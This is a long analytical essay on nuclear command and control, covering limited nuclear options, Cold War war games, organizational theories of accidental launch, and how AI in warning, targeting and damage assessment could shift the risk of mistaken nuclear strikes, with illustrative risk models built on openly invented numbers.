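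The Reagan administration believed that better equipment could solve much of the problem, and it planned to spend $18 billion over five years so that Washington could fire a few warning shots, wait for the reply and respond in proportion. If a government can choose only between surrender and all-out retaliation, an enemy may not believe its threat to answer a small attack. The case for selective options is stronger if a country also has a secure reserve, such as submarines at sea. Its leader can wait because those weapons will still be available later, and the enemy has a reason to stop because the weapons could still destroy the enemy's cities.

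Carter's account also partly supports this side. He expected that the United States would mostly want a limited response when the attack itself had been limited, and such an attack would leave more of the US command system working. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against plans for a long exchange between the two main powers and weakest against a single limited reply in a regional war. The specialists were guessing to some extent. *Protracted Nuclear War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that in the related dispute over whether the United States could fight a nuclear war for weeks or months, almost everyone knew he was "groping in the dark."

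### What the war games can show

The game most often cited in this dispute is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in 1983 with several hundred participants. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger secretly made decisions for the American side through a stand-in. The Pentagon has declassified the official report, but with heavy redactions, so most accounts of the game, including War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, rely on Paul Bracken, who observed it; Phillip Karber, who helped create it; and a magazine-style account by the journalist William Langewiesche.

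In their version, the game began with a biological attack on the West German capital, and NATO took four days to find out who was responsible. The Soviets then invaded. When NATO's defenses began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind, and both sides moved on to larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

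The continental United States had not been hit when Weinberger gave that order, so its command system should have been largely intact. Proud Prophet supports Ball's conclusion that limits would fail, but not his main reason. In the game, the limits failed because the players distrusted each other and followed existing doctrine.

Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Their reaction to limited strikes shows what those experts expected, not necessarily what Soviet leaders would have done. The best-supported finding is the official report's observation that signals one team thought were obvious often confused the other, "even in a game."

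The script for NATO's Able Archer exercise later that year also moved from a limited nuclear strike to a larger one. After the first strike failed to stop the invaders, commanders requested follow-on nuclear strikes and carried them out on the exercise's last morning, according to the National Security Archive. NATO wrote that ending in advance, so it is not evidence of how a real war would go.

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) reports that a more recent game about a war between the United States and China was played 15 times and ended in general nuclear war three times. That is 20 percent, but with so few games, the underlying rate for that design could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. The game also left out ethics and wider politics, both of which might make a real leader stop. These games give reason to think that escalation is a serious danger, but not that it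 is inevitable.

### Giving the order to stop

The president's authority covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. Saltini and colleagues quote a Defense Department description of NC3 as necessary for the authorized "employment and/or termination" of nuclear operations. They also cite a speech in which General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said more simply that the system lets the country know when to shoot, know that the order is authentic, and "know when to stop."

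A stop order can turn back bombers and cancel strikes that crews haven't yet carried out, but it can't recall a launched ballistic missile. It also has to reach every crew. If 20 units each had an independent 95 percent chance of receiving it, the chance that all 20 did would be only 36 percent. A lost message is less dangerous when a unit is waiting for orders, because American forces are not supposed to fire without one. The danger is greater when a unit already has a strike order, or under arrangements such as Perimeter or Britain's letters of last resort, where silence can lead to a launch.

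Ending the war also requires someone on the other side who can agree to stop and make their forces obey. Weinberger's stated policy was to be able to end a major war on favorable terms, but American military leaders had also suggested attacking the Soviet leadership. Carter asked who would then be left to negotiate. The hotline was also vulnerable in 1985, because all its terminals were in places the other side was likely to attack. Carter suggested that the two governments could agree in advance to use high-frequency radio, which should work again once the atmosphere recovered.

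### Choosing new targets with AI

Adaptive targeting means changing the list of targets as new information arrives. Saltini and colleagues describe how AI might combine satellite images and other intelligence, rank the targets and recommend strikes for officers to approve. After a strike, it would look for signs of damage and update the list. They accept that much of this is inference, since most details are classified. There appears to be no public evidence that the United States uses AI to assess nuclear damage.

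Speed is attractive because a surviving mobile launcher may fire or move before anyone can strike it again. Software could also search far more images than the few analysts likely to be working could. On a ship, a network could send new target data straight to the weapon systems, which would save time and prevent the errors people make when copying data by hand. But it would remove a person who might have noticed that the new target made no sense.

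The software would have almost no real examples to learn from. Only two nuclear weapons have been used in war, both in 1945, and no country has exploded one above ground since 1980. Modern satellites have therefore never photographed a missile base or a city after a nuclear strike. Developers could use simulations or the plentiful pictures of damage from ordinary bombs. But ordinary bombs don't produce the same fires, smoke or radio disruption, and a simulation contains only the effects its designers expected.

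Even fairly accurate software could cause needless strikes. Suppose a country attacks 50 targets and destroys 40, and software classifies each target correctly 90 percent of the time. It would list 13 targets as survivors, but four of those would already be destroyed, and it would miss one real survivor. If smoke and lost data cut its accuracy to 70 percent, it would list 19 survivors, 12 of them already destroyed. A leader who struck everything on that list would use 12 nuclear weapons for no military gain, and the enemy could easily see those strikes as deliberate escalation.

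Officers would struggle to catch such errors. In earlier false alarms, they telephoned sensor sites and compared screens at several command posts, but a large attack could destroy the sites, the posts and the lines between them. The remaining staff might be a small, exhausted team on an aircraft, with the software's summary but little of the data behind it. People would therefore be least able to check AI at the stage where McGuire, the former State Department official, thinks it might make some of the decisions.

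Experience during the war might not help much either. Durkalec and his co-authors expect leaders' confidence in new technology to depend on how it has performed earlier in the conflict. If so, leaders who had seen software judge conventional damage well for weeks could trust it too much after the first nuclear explosion. To make its output easier to question, designers could have the software show when each report arrived and which sensors had stopped working, and label a target "unknown" when it lacked evidence. Planners would also have to decide in advance not to treat "unknown" as a reason to strike again.

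## Whether the command system or the leader determines the outcome

During the 1980s and early 1990s, several American scholars argued that the organizations running nuclear weapons could bring about a war that neither side's leader intended. They therefore thought it was a mistake to judge the danger of nuclear war mainly by what leaders wanted.

The political scientist John Steinbruner argued in a 1981 article that an enemy could disable a country's command system with a small part of its arsenal, so leaders who expected an attack would feel pressure to fire early. Paul Bracken's 1983 book, *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, focused on how the two sides had each connected their warning systems so closely to their forces that one side's precautions could trigger the other's. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes him calling this "shift from loose to tight coupling" the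 greatest single change in nuclear forces in 20 years. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* compares the danger with 1914, when no single dictator or event pushed Europe into war.

Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) traced three decades of attempts to protect the American command system and found it still vulnerable. In a 1993 book, he argued that military plans and routines on both sides favored a prompt launch. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined how small failures in such complex organizations can combine into accidents nobody foresaw. A war might therefore start without a leader giving in to any pressure.

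Leaving accidents aside, their work adds up to an argument in five steps:

1. A small attack could destroy the command centers.
2. Military planners therefore want to be able to fire before that happens.
3. Firing that quickly requires routines that people have prepared and practiced.
4. The routines limit what the leader can learn and choose.
5. The leader therefore mostly ratifies what the organization is already set up to do.

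### Vulnerable command and the pressure for speed

There is good evidence that command systems are vulnerable to attack. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system, and thought 1 percent was probably enough. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, puts the number at a few dozen warheads. A former support officer for the Strategic Air Command's airborne command post, he recalls near panic in his unit when studies predicted that electromagnetic pulses would leave the pilots unable to steer. The military has since fixed some of these weaknesses, but he still expected the command network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, also sees growing threats to command systems around the world.

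In peacetime, the main aim is to prevent unauthorized use, which outside analysts call negative control. Steinbruner explained that an organization that kept all its peacetime restrictions in a crisis might lose its leaders before they could give an order. Commanders therefore shift toward positive control, which means making sure that orders get through and that crews obey them. He added that leaders would have a powerful incentive to start the war themselves if they concluded that an attack on their command system was unavoidable.

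In the United States, vulnerability led to plans to act quickly. Blair describes launch on warning and predelegation as the two ways the government adapted to it. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that official policy was to be able to absorb a first wave of attacks, but that the military never accepted this in practice. He called the result a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch".

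### How the Soviet Union responded to the same weakness

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet leaders responded differently. His *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021) describes a late-1960s dispute that became known as the "small civil war". The defense minister wanted large numbers of simple missiles in weakly protected silos, with the option of striking first. A rival group wanted stronger silos and a strategy of retaliating after an attack. A commission studied the question for over a year and sided with the rival group, and the Defense Council confirmed that choice in July 1969.

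Engineers then designed a command system to suit the strategy. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the missiles physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the leaders received a warning, they could send a "preliminary command", which only made it possible to transmit a launch order later. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to respond.

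Soviet planners expected to lose most of their land-based missiles. In one document, the military assumed that only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that considers this enough has much less reason to launch quickly. In the early 1980s, as American missiles became more accurate, the Soviet military prepared to fire while an attack was under way, but only after the first explosions.

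If Podvig is right, the second step of the argument doesn't follow from the first, because vulnerable command can also lead a government to build backup command posts and plan to retaliate late. But Soviet leaders' choice was not completely free, because they had no radars far enough forward to detect missiles early, and satellites would have added little time for a decision.

His evidence has limits too. Hardly any documents about Soviet false alarms are available, so he relies on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. In 2021 he wrote that Soviet leaders hadn't considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, but in 2025 he wrote that they had considered and rejected it. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig uses Soviet archives to argue that Moscow never sought the ability to win by striking first, which is a separate question from launch on warning.

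Other sources contradict him more directly. An earlier book chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, calls "the counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike" the main option in Soviet doctrine. A 2015 Carnegie Endowment analysis notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever said it would rely mostly on a retaliatory strike. Blair writes that in the early 1980s the Soviets acquired warning satellites comparable to the American ones. Some of this disagreement may be about terminology, because a Russian term that Podvig translates as "launch from under attack" may be what others call launch on warning.

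Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as grounds for nuclear use. Podvig accepts that Russia is technically able to launch on warning, but thinks the statement may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain. His account shows that a vulnerable command system does not necessarily lead to a plan to fire first or on warning, though it cannot establish what a frightened Soviet leader would have done.

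### What routines do to judgment

The third step is hard to dispute. Blair and his crewmate practiced so often that they could fire scores of missiles within one or two minutes of an order. He also reports that warning crews lost their jobs on the spot for taking eight minutes, instead of the allotted three, to cancel the two most frightening false alarms. Any crew that heard about this would have had a strong reason to decide faster.

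But a routine can also slow people down. The Soviet preliminary command was designed to do this, and SAC's revised alert rule of 1980 made its officers wait for better evidence. People also don't always follow routines. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an automatic alert order to about 30 Soviet missile command centers. Only one center put its forces on alert, and people at the others recognized the order as a mistake.

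For anyone worried about accidents, as Sagan was, the one center that obeyed matters more than the rest. A similar problem occurred in the United States in 1980, when the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already ruled out an attack. In both cases, an organization did something that nobody with the full facts wanted. Neither action came close to a nuclear launch, so the cases show that organizations can keep following routines without a good reason, but not that doing so could lead to war.

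Blair's best evidence for the fourth step is his claim that a Cold War president could have chosen a major strike that supposedly avoided Soviet cities and then discovered that it had destroyed all the large ones, because the target plans were badly designed. Senior civilians tried to check whether the strike options matched the president's instructions, but military planners refused them access. If Blair is right, planners could have defeated a president's intention to limit the killing even when the president was calm, well advised and obeyed.

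### Would the leader only ratify?

The last step has the weakest support, because no leader is known to have decided whether to launch on a warning that officers believed. Blair reports that George W. Bush and Barack Obama were each told of ambiguous missile launches as they happened. Neither ordered a strike, but an ambiguous launch puts far less pressure on a president than a confident report of hundreds of missiles. Even Boris Yeltsin's part in the 1995 alarm is doubtful. Podvig found no disinterested source confirming that Yeltsin used his command terminal that day, and he found some evidence that officials demonstrated it to him the next day.

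The remaining evidence comes from exercises. According to Blair, people who stand in for the president still complain that the procedure "jams" them into deciding too soon. He also says that Jimmy Carter, taking part in an exercise himself, reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack. Blair heard this from a general who was standing next to Carter. He offers the story as a warning about haste, but it also suggests that the president's temper mattered, since a calmer president might have followed the same procedure and ordered a much smaller attack.

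The Cuban missile crisis is a real case of a leader refusing to ratify a planned attack. Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the site that fired it. On October 27, 1962, a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, but Kennedy held off on the attack.

Steinbruner emphasized the events that Kennedy didn't control. An American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The Navy hunted Soviet submarines on a large scale, and the committee managing the crisis didn't know in advance. Air units in the southern United States were preparing well before leaders in Washington focused on the problem. On the Soviet side, officers in Cuba fired at the U-2 without Moscow's permission.

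Steinbruner also warned that the crisis was a poor guide to later ones, because neither side had fully developed its command system. If so, it can't show whether a leader can restrain a modern command system. Kennedy's case still counts against the claim that leaders approve whatever the organization has prepared, but he had hours of discussion, and the decision concerned a conventional air strike. His case provides little evidence about what a president would do with seven minutes to decide and missiles on the way.

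### Civilian control and the reforms since the Cold War

Peter Feaver, the political scientist who testified at the Senate hearing in 2017, treated the command system as something civilians had repeatedly changed. His 1992 book, *Guarding the Guardians*, distinguished assertive control, in which civilians keep physical control of the weapons, from delegation to the military. In the United States, a civilian agency kept custody of the first bombs, the military took over most of the arsenal during the 1950s, and civilians regained some control in the 1960s by adding permissive action links.

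On this view, the pressures on a president partly reflect earlier presidents' decisions. Blair's account of the planners is a good reply, since civilians can't control plans they aren't allowed to see. Lyndon Johnson's example supports both men, because he corrected the predelegation instructions in 1968, but only after they had been in force for years.

Reforms since the Cold War have also been uneven. Around 1993, Bill Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, quietly withdrew the launch authority that earlier presidents had delegated, but they left the codes needed for a valid launch order spread around the military. Blair learned of the withdrawal from senior generals, and Perry confirmed it. In 1994, the United States and Russia agreed to remove targets from their missiles. In 2013, Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning but keep the option.

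In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, Podvig (2006) argued that removing targets from missiles and deciding not to launch on warning would leave the technical ability to launch on warning intact, so leaders could reverse both steps within minutes if a warning looked serious. He also calculated that if each side cut its forces on alert to about 500 warheads, fewer Russian missiles would survive a first strike than with the larger forces of 2005. Russia would therefore have no less reason to fire early. Presidents have changed policy and who holds authority, but have done much less about how fast officers must handle a warning.

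### A strong claim and a weaker one

The strong version of the thesis is that a leader's intent hardly matters once a crisis begins. The weaker version is that the command system sets the range of likely outcomes, and the leader's intent determines the outcome within that range.

An experiment could separate the leader's effect on the outcome from the command procedure's by varying both. The table shows invented numbers for the share of exercises that would end in a launch under each combination.

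| | Cautious leader | Aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim, fast procedure | 85% | 90% |
| Strong claim, slow procedure | 10% | 15% |
| Weaker claim, fast procedure | 40% | 90% |
| Weaker claim, slow procedure | 5% | 60% |

If the strong claim is right, changing the procedure changes the launch rate by 75 percentage points, while replacing the leader changes it by only five. If the weaker claim is right, both have a large effect.

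Nobody has published such an experiment with former presidents or senior officials. The existing studies fit the weaker claim better. In the Princeton simulation, about a third of participants reportedly refused to launch, although they had the same deadline and three options as everyone else. In the survey about a war with Iran, changing which strike people saw first changed some people's answers but not most. Records of exercises with actual presidents would be better evidence. Researchers could check how often presidents departed from the recommendation, and whether they did so less often when they had less time.

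The Soviet decision of 1969 only partly separates the two claims. It shows that political leaders can shape a command system, but those leaders had more than a year and no missiles in flight. A successor who inherited the system could still have found it hard to resist. The intent of whoever approved the system decades earlier may therefore matter most.

### Why deliberate first use is the hardest case

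A president who decides to use nuclear weapons first has an intact command system, because the enemy hasn't attacked it. The president faces no deadline from incoming missiles, and the process begins with the president's own wish to strike, so most of the five steps don't apply. Blair himself described first use as the case with no guardrails, in which a misguided or rattled president could end the discussion at any time and give the order.

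Blair answers that the command system still makes first use more likely. Striking first is much easier than retaliating because every headquarters and communication link is still working. A president close to war might learn that retaliation depends on a command network that may not survive and that launch on warning is unreliable. First use could then look like the least bad option. This argument resembles Steinbruner's point about the incentive to start a war, and it is plausible for a crisis between two nuclear powers. It doesn't explain an unprovoked attack or an attack on a country without nuclear weapons.

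The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, were cases of first use, and the organization made much of the decision. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Harry Truman's decision as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. But on August 10, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority, and none were. Truman went along with the project's plans until he chose to stop them, which fits the weaker claim well.

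### Whether AI would tighten or loosen the links

Recent writing on AI addresses several of the five steps, though mostly with arguments rather than measurements. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks, say that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while the department concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mention one nuclear use of AI that is making progress, protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. If it works, it would make the command system harder to disable and so reduce the pressure for speed that the system's vulnerability creates.

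Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees risks in AI but also some stabilizing uses, such as better early warning. He counts automated launch authority among the gravest risks, but thinks it is well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He considers the risks from systems outside nuclear command subtler. An error in software that analyzes ordinary intelligence could pass from one program to another until it affected a nuclear recommendation, which officers under stress might trust too much. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were seeing. Bracken worried about close links between warning systems and weapons, and Shanahan's argument extends that worry to systems not designed for nuclear use.

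Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That is still true only if AI used for cybersecurity doesn't count. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help a president ask better questions, if there was time.

If software shortened attack assessment, the president could have more time to think, and a response would follow less automatically from a warning. But planners could instead use the saved time to launch earlier, or to keep launch on warning possible against missiles with shorter flight times, and the president would have no more time than before. To ensure that the president got the extra time, officials would have to reserve it for deliberation before installing the software.

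## Whether the judgments before the order are the decisive ones

Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern the leader's final decision. Several specialists think the greater danger lies in the judgments officers and officials make before a leader decides whether to order a strike. If those earlier judgments largely settle the outcome, a government that handed them to software could let the software determine the launch decision even though a human still made it.

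### The argument and its premises

Those who consider the judgments before the order decisive argue that a leader's only information about an attack comes from the people and machines at the earlier steps. They add that those steps use up most of the time and set the warning's stated level of confidence, and that few leaders could overrule a confident warning within minutes. They conclude that automation matters most at the steps before the order.

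Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, describes a nuclear order as the end of a process involving many interdependent systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them. In a real crisis, he writes, there "may be no time to question" how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. An enemy could make matters worse by faking audio or video of a leader's statements.

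Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), warn that decision-makers may find themselves "more trapped by AI advice than empowered". In their example, a warning algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn to look for signs that mean little in practice, and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

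Kimball (2026), the association's director, extends the argument from warnings to options in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, writing that a president with little time might choose among options devised by algorithms. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they have to.

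People can argue that the judgments before the order are the decisive ones without believing that any government will hand the launch decision to a machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that none is likely to, but argues that AI is already making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through miscalculation.

AI is already used in some of the work that precedes the order. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. The data could be anything from maintenance records to missile warnings.

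### How well the premises hold

The premise about information is mostly true of sensor data. But a president also knows things that no warning system supplies, such as whether relations with Moscow are calm, and may be able to telephone the other leader. These sources can cast doubt on a warning, though they can rarely prove that no missiles are coming.

The premise that the president has little time to decide fits a large missile attack, which may leave seven minutes of the missiles' thirty-minute flight for the decision, but not a regional war that unfolds over days.

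The claim that few leaders could overrule a confident warning has the least evidence behind it. Thirty years after the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov told the BBC that if he had reported an attack to his superiors, "nobody would have said a word against it", according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* Petrov knew his superiors, but he was guessing how they would have responded. Kahn and colleagues note that there is little behavioral research on automation bias in military settings, and their own participants were cadets and members of the public.

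Even if all three premises are true, they show only that an error made before the order can cause a disaster. Showing that automation matters *most* at that stage would require comparing it with the other steps.

### The same argument about conventional targeting

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) makes a parallel argument about conventional weapons. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The argument concerns AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan and act by themselves. Militaries want these agents to combine drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture, a task called data fusion.

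An agent doing this work would make many decisions that people used to make. It could choose which sensor to consult next and when to ask a human. It could interpret conflicting reports, such as a drone image showing four vehicles, a patrol's description of "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request that implies a different number. It could also divide a commander's goal into smaller goals and change its approach based on information stored from an earlier mission.

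Davidovic thinks human judgment counts only if it helps explain why the outcome happened. She imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder scene and owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor decides to charge the innocent man, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. In Davidovic's view, a commander who approves a strike based on data that an agent selected is in the prosecutor's position, and the final approval is "little more than window-dressing".

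She considers two ways humans might still have control. The first is through the judgment of the people who designed and tested the agent, but she thinks an agent that revises its own plans takes the outcome too far from anything they intended. The second is by supervising the agent as it works, but she argues that nobody could keep up without a second AI system, which would have to do some interpreting of its own.

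Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements could be true without resolving the issue Davidovic raises.

Agahi cites one strike from that war as a warning about acting on intelligence that nobody has properly verified. The strike hit a school in Minab on February 28 and killed more than 150 people. Arab News reports that the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. If flawed intelligence was the cause, the case shows that a human giving final approval can miss an earlier error, but it doesn't show whether AI makes such errors more likely.

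Davidovic's argument applies only partly to nuclear weapons. She names two main causes of any strike, the intentions behind the mission and the data about the targets. In a conventional campaign, a government has already decided to use force, so the data mostly determine who gets hit. In a nuclear crisis, the leader still has to decide whether to strike at all. A president responding to a missile warning resembles the prosecutor but is in a worse position, because a prosecutor can send the police back for more evidence. A president who wants to strike first is more like a prosecutor who has decided to bring charges regardless of the evidence.

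Her argument also depends on the software being an agent. She found no public evidence that even Anduril's Lattice, the commercial battle-management system she uses as an example, has a language model at its core. Her conclusions therefore apply more to software that militaries might build next than to the missile warning software they are known to use.

### A chain of filters

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a false alarm as having to pass a series of checks, from the first missile display conference to the president's decision whether to launch, which gives a way to compare the steps. The real conferences of 1980 were less orderly than the model, but a mistaken launch would still have required every check to fail.

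A model with two filters, the officers and the leader, is enough to test the argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 false alarms a year, officers declare one in 10,000 of them real, and the leader strikes in response to 10 percent of those. The expected number of mistaken strikes is then 100 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years on average.

Because the rates multiply, halving the officers' error rate halves the risk, and so does halving the share of false warnings on which the leader strikes. A step does not matter more because it comes earlier in the chain. A government with money for one reform should choose the step it can improve most cheaply.

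The officers, however, filter out far more false alarms than the leader does. They stop 9,999 out of 10,000, while the leader stops nine out of ten. If the leader approved a strike on every warning that the officers declared real, the risk would rise tenfold. If the officers passed on every alarm and the leader still struck on 10 percent, there would be ten mistaken strikes a year. But a leader who received 100 alarms a year would soon stop believing them, so the leader's response depends on how many alarms the officers pass on, which the simple multiplication leaves out.

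### When one step changes another

Suppose new warning software doubles the officers' error rate to one in 5,000 and presents its results so persuasively that the leader strikes on 30 percent of false warnings. The risk becomes 100 × 0.0002 × 0.3, or 0.006 a year, six times what it was. The leader still decides whether to strike, but most of the increase comes from the leader's greater trust in the warnings.

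| Invented case | Officers wrongly declare real | Leader strikes on | Mistaken strikes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.001 |
| Officers make half as many errors | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 0.0005 |
| Leader strikes half as often | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Worse software, more trust | 1 in 5,000 | 30% | 0.006 |
| Better software, more trust | 1 in 50,000 | 30% | 0.0006 |
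| Better software, complete trust | 1 in 50,000 | 100% | 0.002 |

The best reason to give the early steps more weight is that a change in how officers and software produce a warning can alter the leader's behavior as well as the warning's accuracy. The leader's decision comes too late to change the officers' assessment.

Response plans can affect the assessment, though. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a mathematical model of when an intelligence analyst should alert a superior. The analyst has to weigh the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, and allow for the lead time that the response plans assume. If planners want to be able to fire sooner, analysts must warn sooner, on weaker evidence. A decision about retaliation made years earlier can therefore increase the number of false warnings.

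A crisis can also weaken several checks at once. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods the United States and Russia would wait for two kinds of sensor to report an attack, but that in a crisis one kind might be enough. They also assume that a leader might have to decide about an alarm during a crisis that officers had not resolved in time. In one version of their model, leaders never believe a false alarm outside a crisis.

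Suppose that for 98 percent of the year officers wrongly declare one alarm in 20,000 real, and the leader strikes in 9 percent of those cases. During the other 2 percent, a crisis of about a week, the rates are one in 400 and 60 percent. The risk for the year is then about 0.0034, and 87 percent of it comes from the crisis. An analyst who used the average rates for the year, which are one in 10,000 and 10 percent as in the starting point, would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

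In that example, tension causes the danger, and automation plays no part. Software that performs well in peacetime could still mislead people in a crisis, so testing it in calm conditions would reveal little about most of the risk.

### Where the argument holds

Whether the early judgments are decisive depends on how a nuclear war would begin.

| Route to nuclear use | Does the argument hold? | What settles the outcome |
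|---|---|---|
| Response to a false warning | Yes | Whether officers reject the warning, and how much confidence they report |
| Response to a real attack | Partly | Whether the warning arrives in time, then the leader's choice to retaliate or wait |
| Deliberate first use | No | The leader's aims, and whether anyone objects |
| Unauthorized or mistaken execution | No | Locks, codes and crews |
| Follow-on strikes | Partly | Damage reports, and the leader's reading of what the enemy wants |

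False warnings are the clearest case, since people below the leader stopped nearly all the documented ones. But some judgments would still fall to the leader. Barrett and colleagues include the possibility that terrorists explode a nuclear weapon during a crisis between the United States and Russia. The sensors would correctly detect the explosion, and the mistake would be about who was responsible. A president and a few advisers could question that conclusion without technical knowledge.

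In a real attack, the danger before the order is that officers miss or disbelieve a true warning. A country with submarines at sea could then lose its silo missiles, and perhaps its leader, but it could probably still retaliate. If the warning is accurate, the leader also has a real choice about whether to fire at once.

When a leader considers follow-on strikes, the argument that earlier judgments are decisive is strong for damage assessment, because few people would be left to check the reports. But the leader also has to judge whether the enemy is trying to stop, which sensors can't measure.

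The upstream argument fails for deliberate first use because the leader isn't responding to a warning. A borderline case is a president who strikes first because software has wrongly concluded that an enemy is about to attack. This case fits neither of the definitions used by Barrett and colleagues, who define a deliberate first attack as one based on accurate information and an inadvertent attack as one launched by a country that wrongly believes it is already under attack. The accuracy of the leader's information is a sensible test of whether the upstream argument applies. Upstream judgments can be decisive when a leader strikes first out of a mistaken fear, but not when the leader understands the situation and wants to strike anyway. AI could still affect such a leader's choice of targets.

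Unauthorized execution bypasses the leader, so the information the leader receives does not affect it. AI could also contribute to unauthorized execution, for example by helping someone break into the command network, but the safeguards against that are at the execution step.

The claim that early automation matters most therefore depends on how likely each route to nuclear war is. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios and collects 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. It gives no probabilities, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came and the numbers would involve too much guesswork. If false warnings account for 10 percent of the total risk, a sixfold increase in the risk from them raises the total by half. If they account for 60 percent, the same increase makes the total four times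 as high. There is good support for the claim that early automation matters, but not that it matters most, because nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

### The case for automating the early steps

The same premises can support more automation. If a leader is unlikely to overrule a false warning, anything that removes false warnings is valuable. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which might expose a false alarm before it went further. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give decision-makers more time.

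Better warning could also help on the Russian side. A study from RAND, an American research organization, examined how misinterpretation could lead the United States or Russia to launch. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, the study recommends that Washington consider ways to compensate for gaps in Russia's early warning. A Russian officer who could see that no American missiles had left their silos would have less reason to believe a false alarm.

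Shanahan sees benefits in using AI for early warning but expects the risks to outweigh them if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance, as long as governments prioritize preventing catastrophe and preserving human judgment.

The two sides could settle much of their disagreement by measuring how far software reduces errors and how far it increases trust, because automation reduces the risk only if errors fall by a larger factor than trust rises. In the table above, better software cuts the officers' errors to a fifth while the leader's trust triples, so the risk falls by 40 percent. If the leader came to accept every warning, the risk would be double the starting point, even with a fifth of the errors.

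Leaders can reasonably trust a more accurate system more, and a leader who refused to would sometimes ignore a real attack. Trust becomes dangerous when it grows faster than accuracy. That seems most likely where leaders and officers rarely find out that the software was wrong, and they have few chances to learn this because serious missile warnings are rare.

### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

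*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example one in 10 million a year. The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once told reactor designers which safety features to include. By 1986 they had also set a measurable goal of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. The regulators explain such goals with the example of a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, using whatever device the skydiver chooses.

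To estimate the risk of a launch, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of what might follow from one fault. Suppose an AI program produces false evidence of an attack. Other systems might correct it automatically. If they don't, operators might catch the error by checking the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, someone recommends a strike based on the false evidence. The analysts would multiply the chances of each failure, repeat this for every kind of starting fault, and add up the results. If the total is above the ceiling, the government would have to remove some of the AI or strengthen the safeguards.

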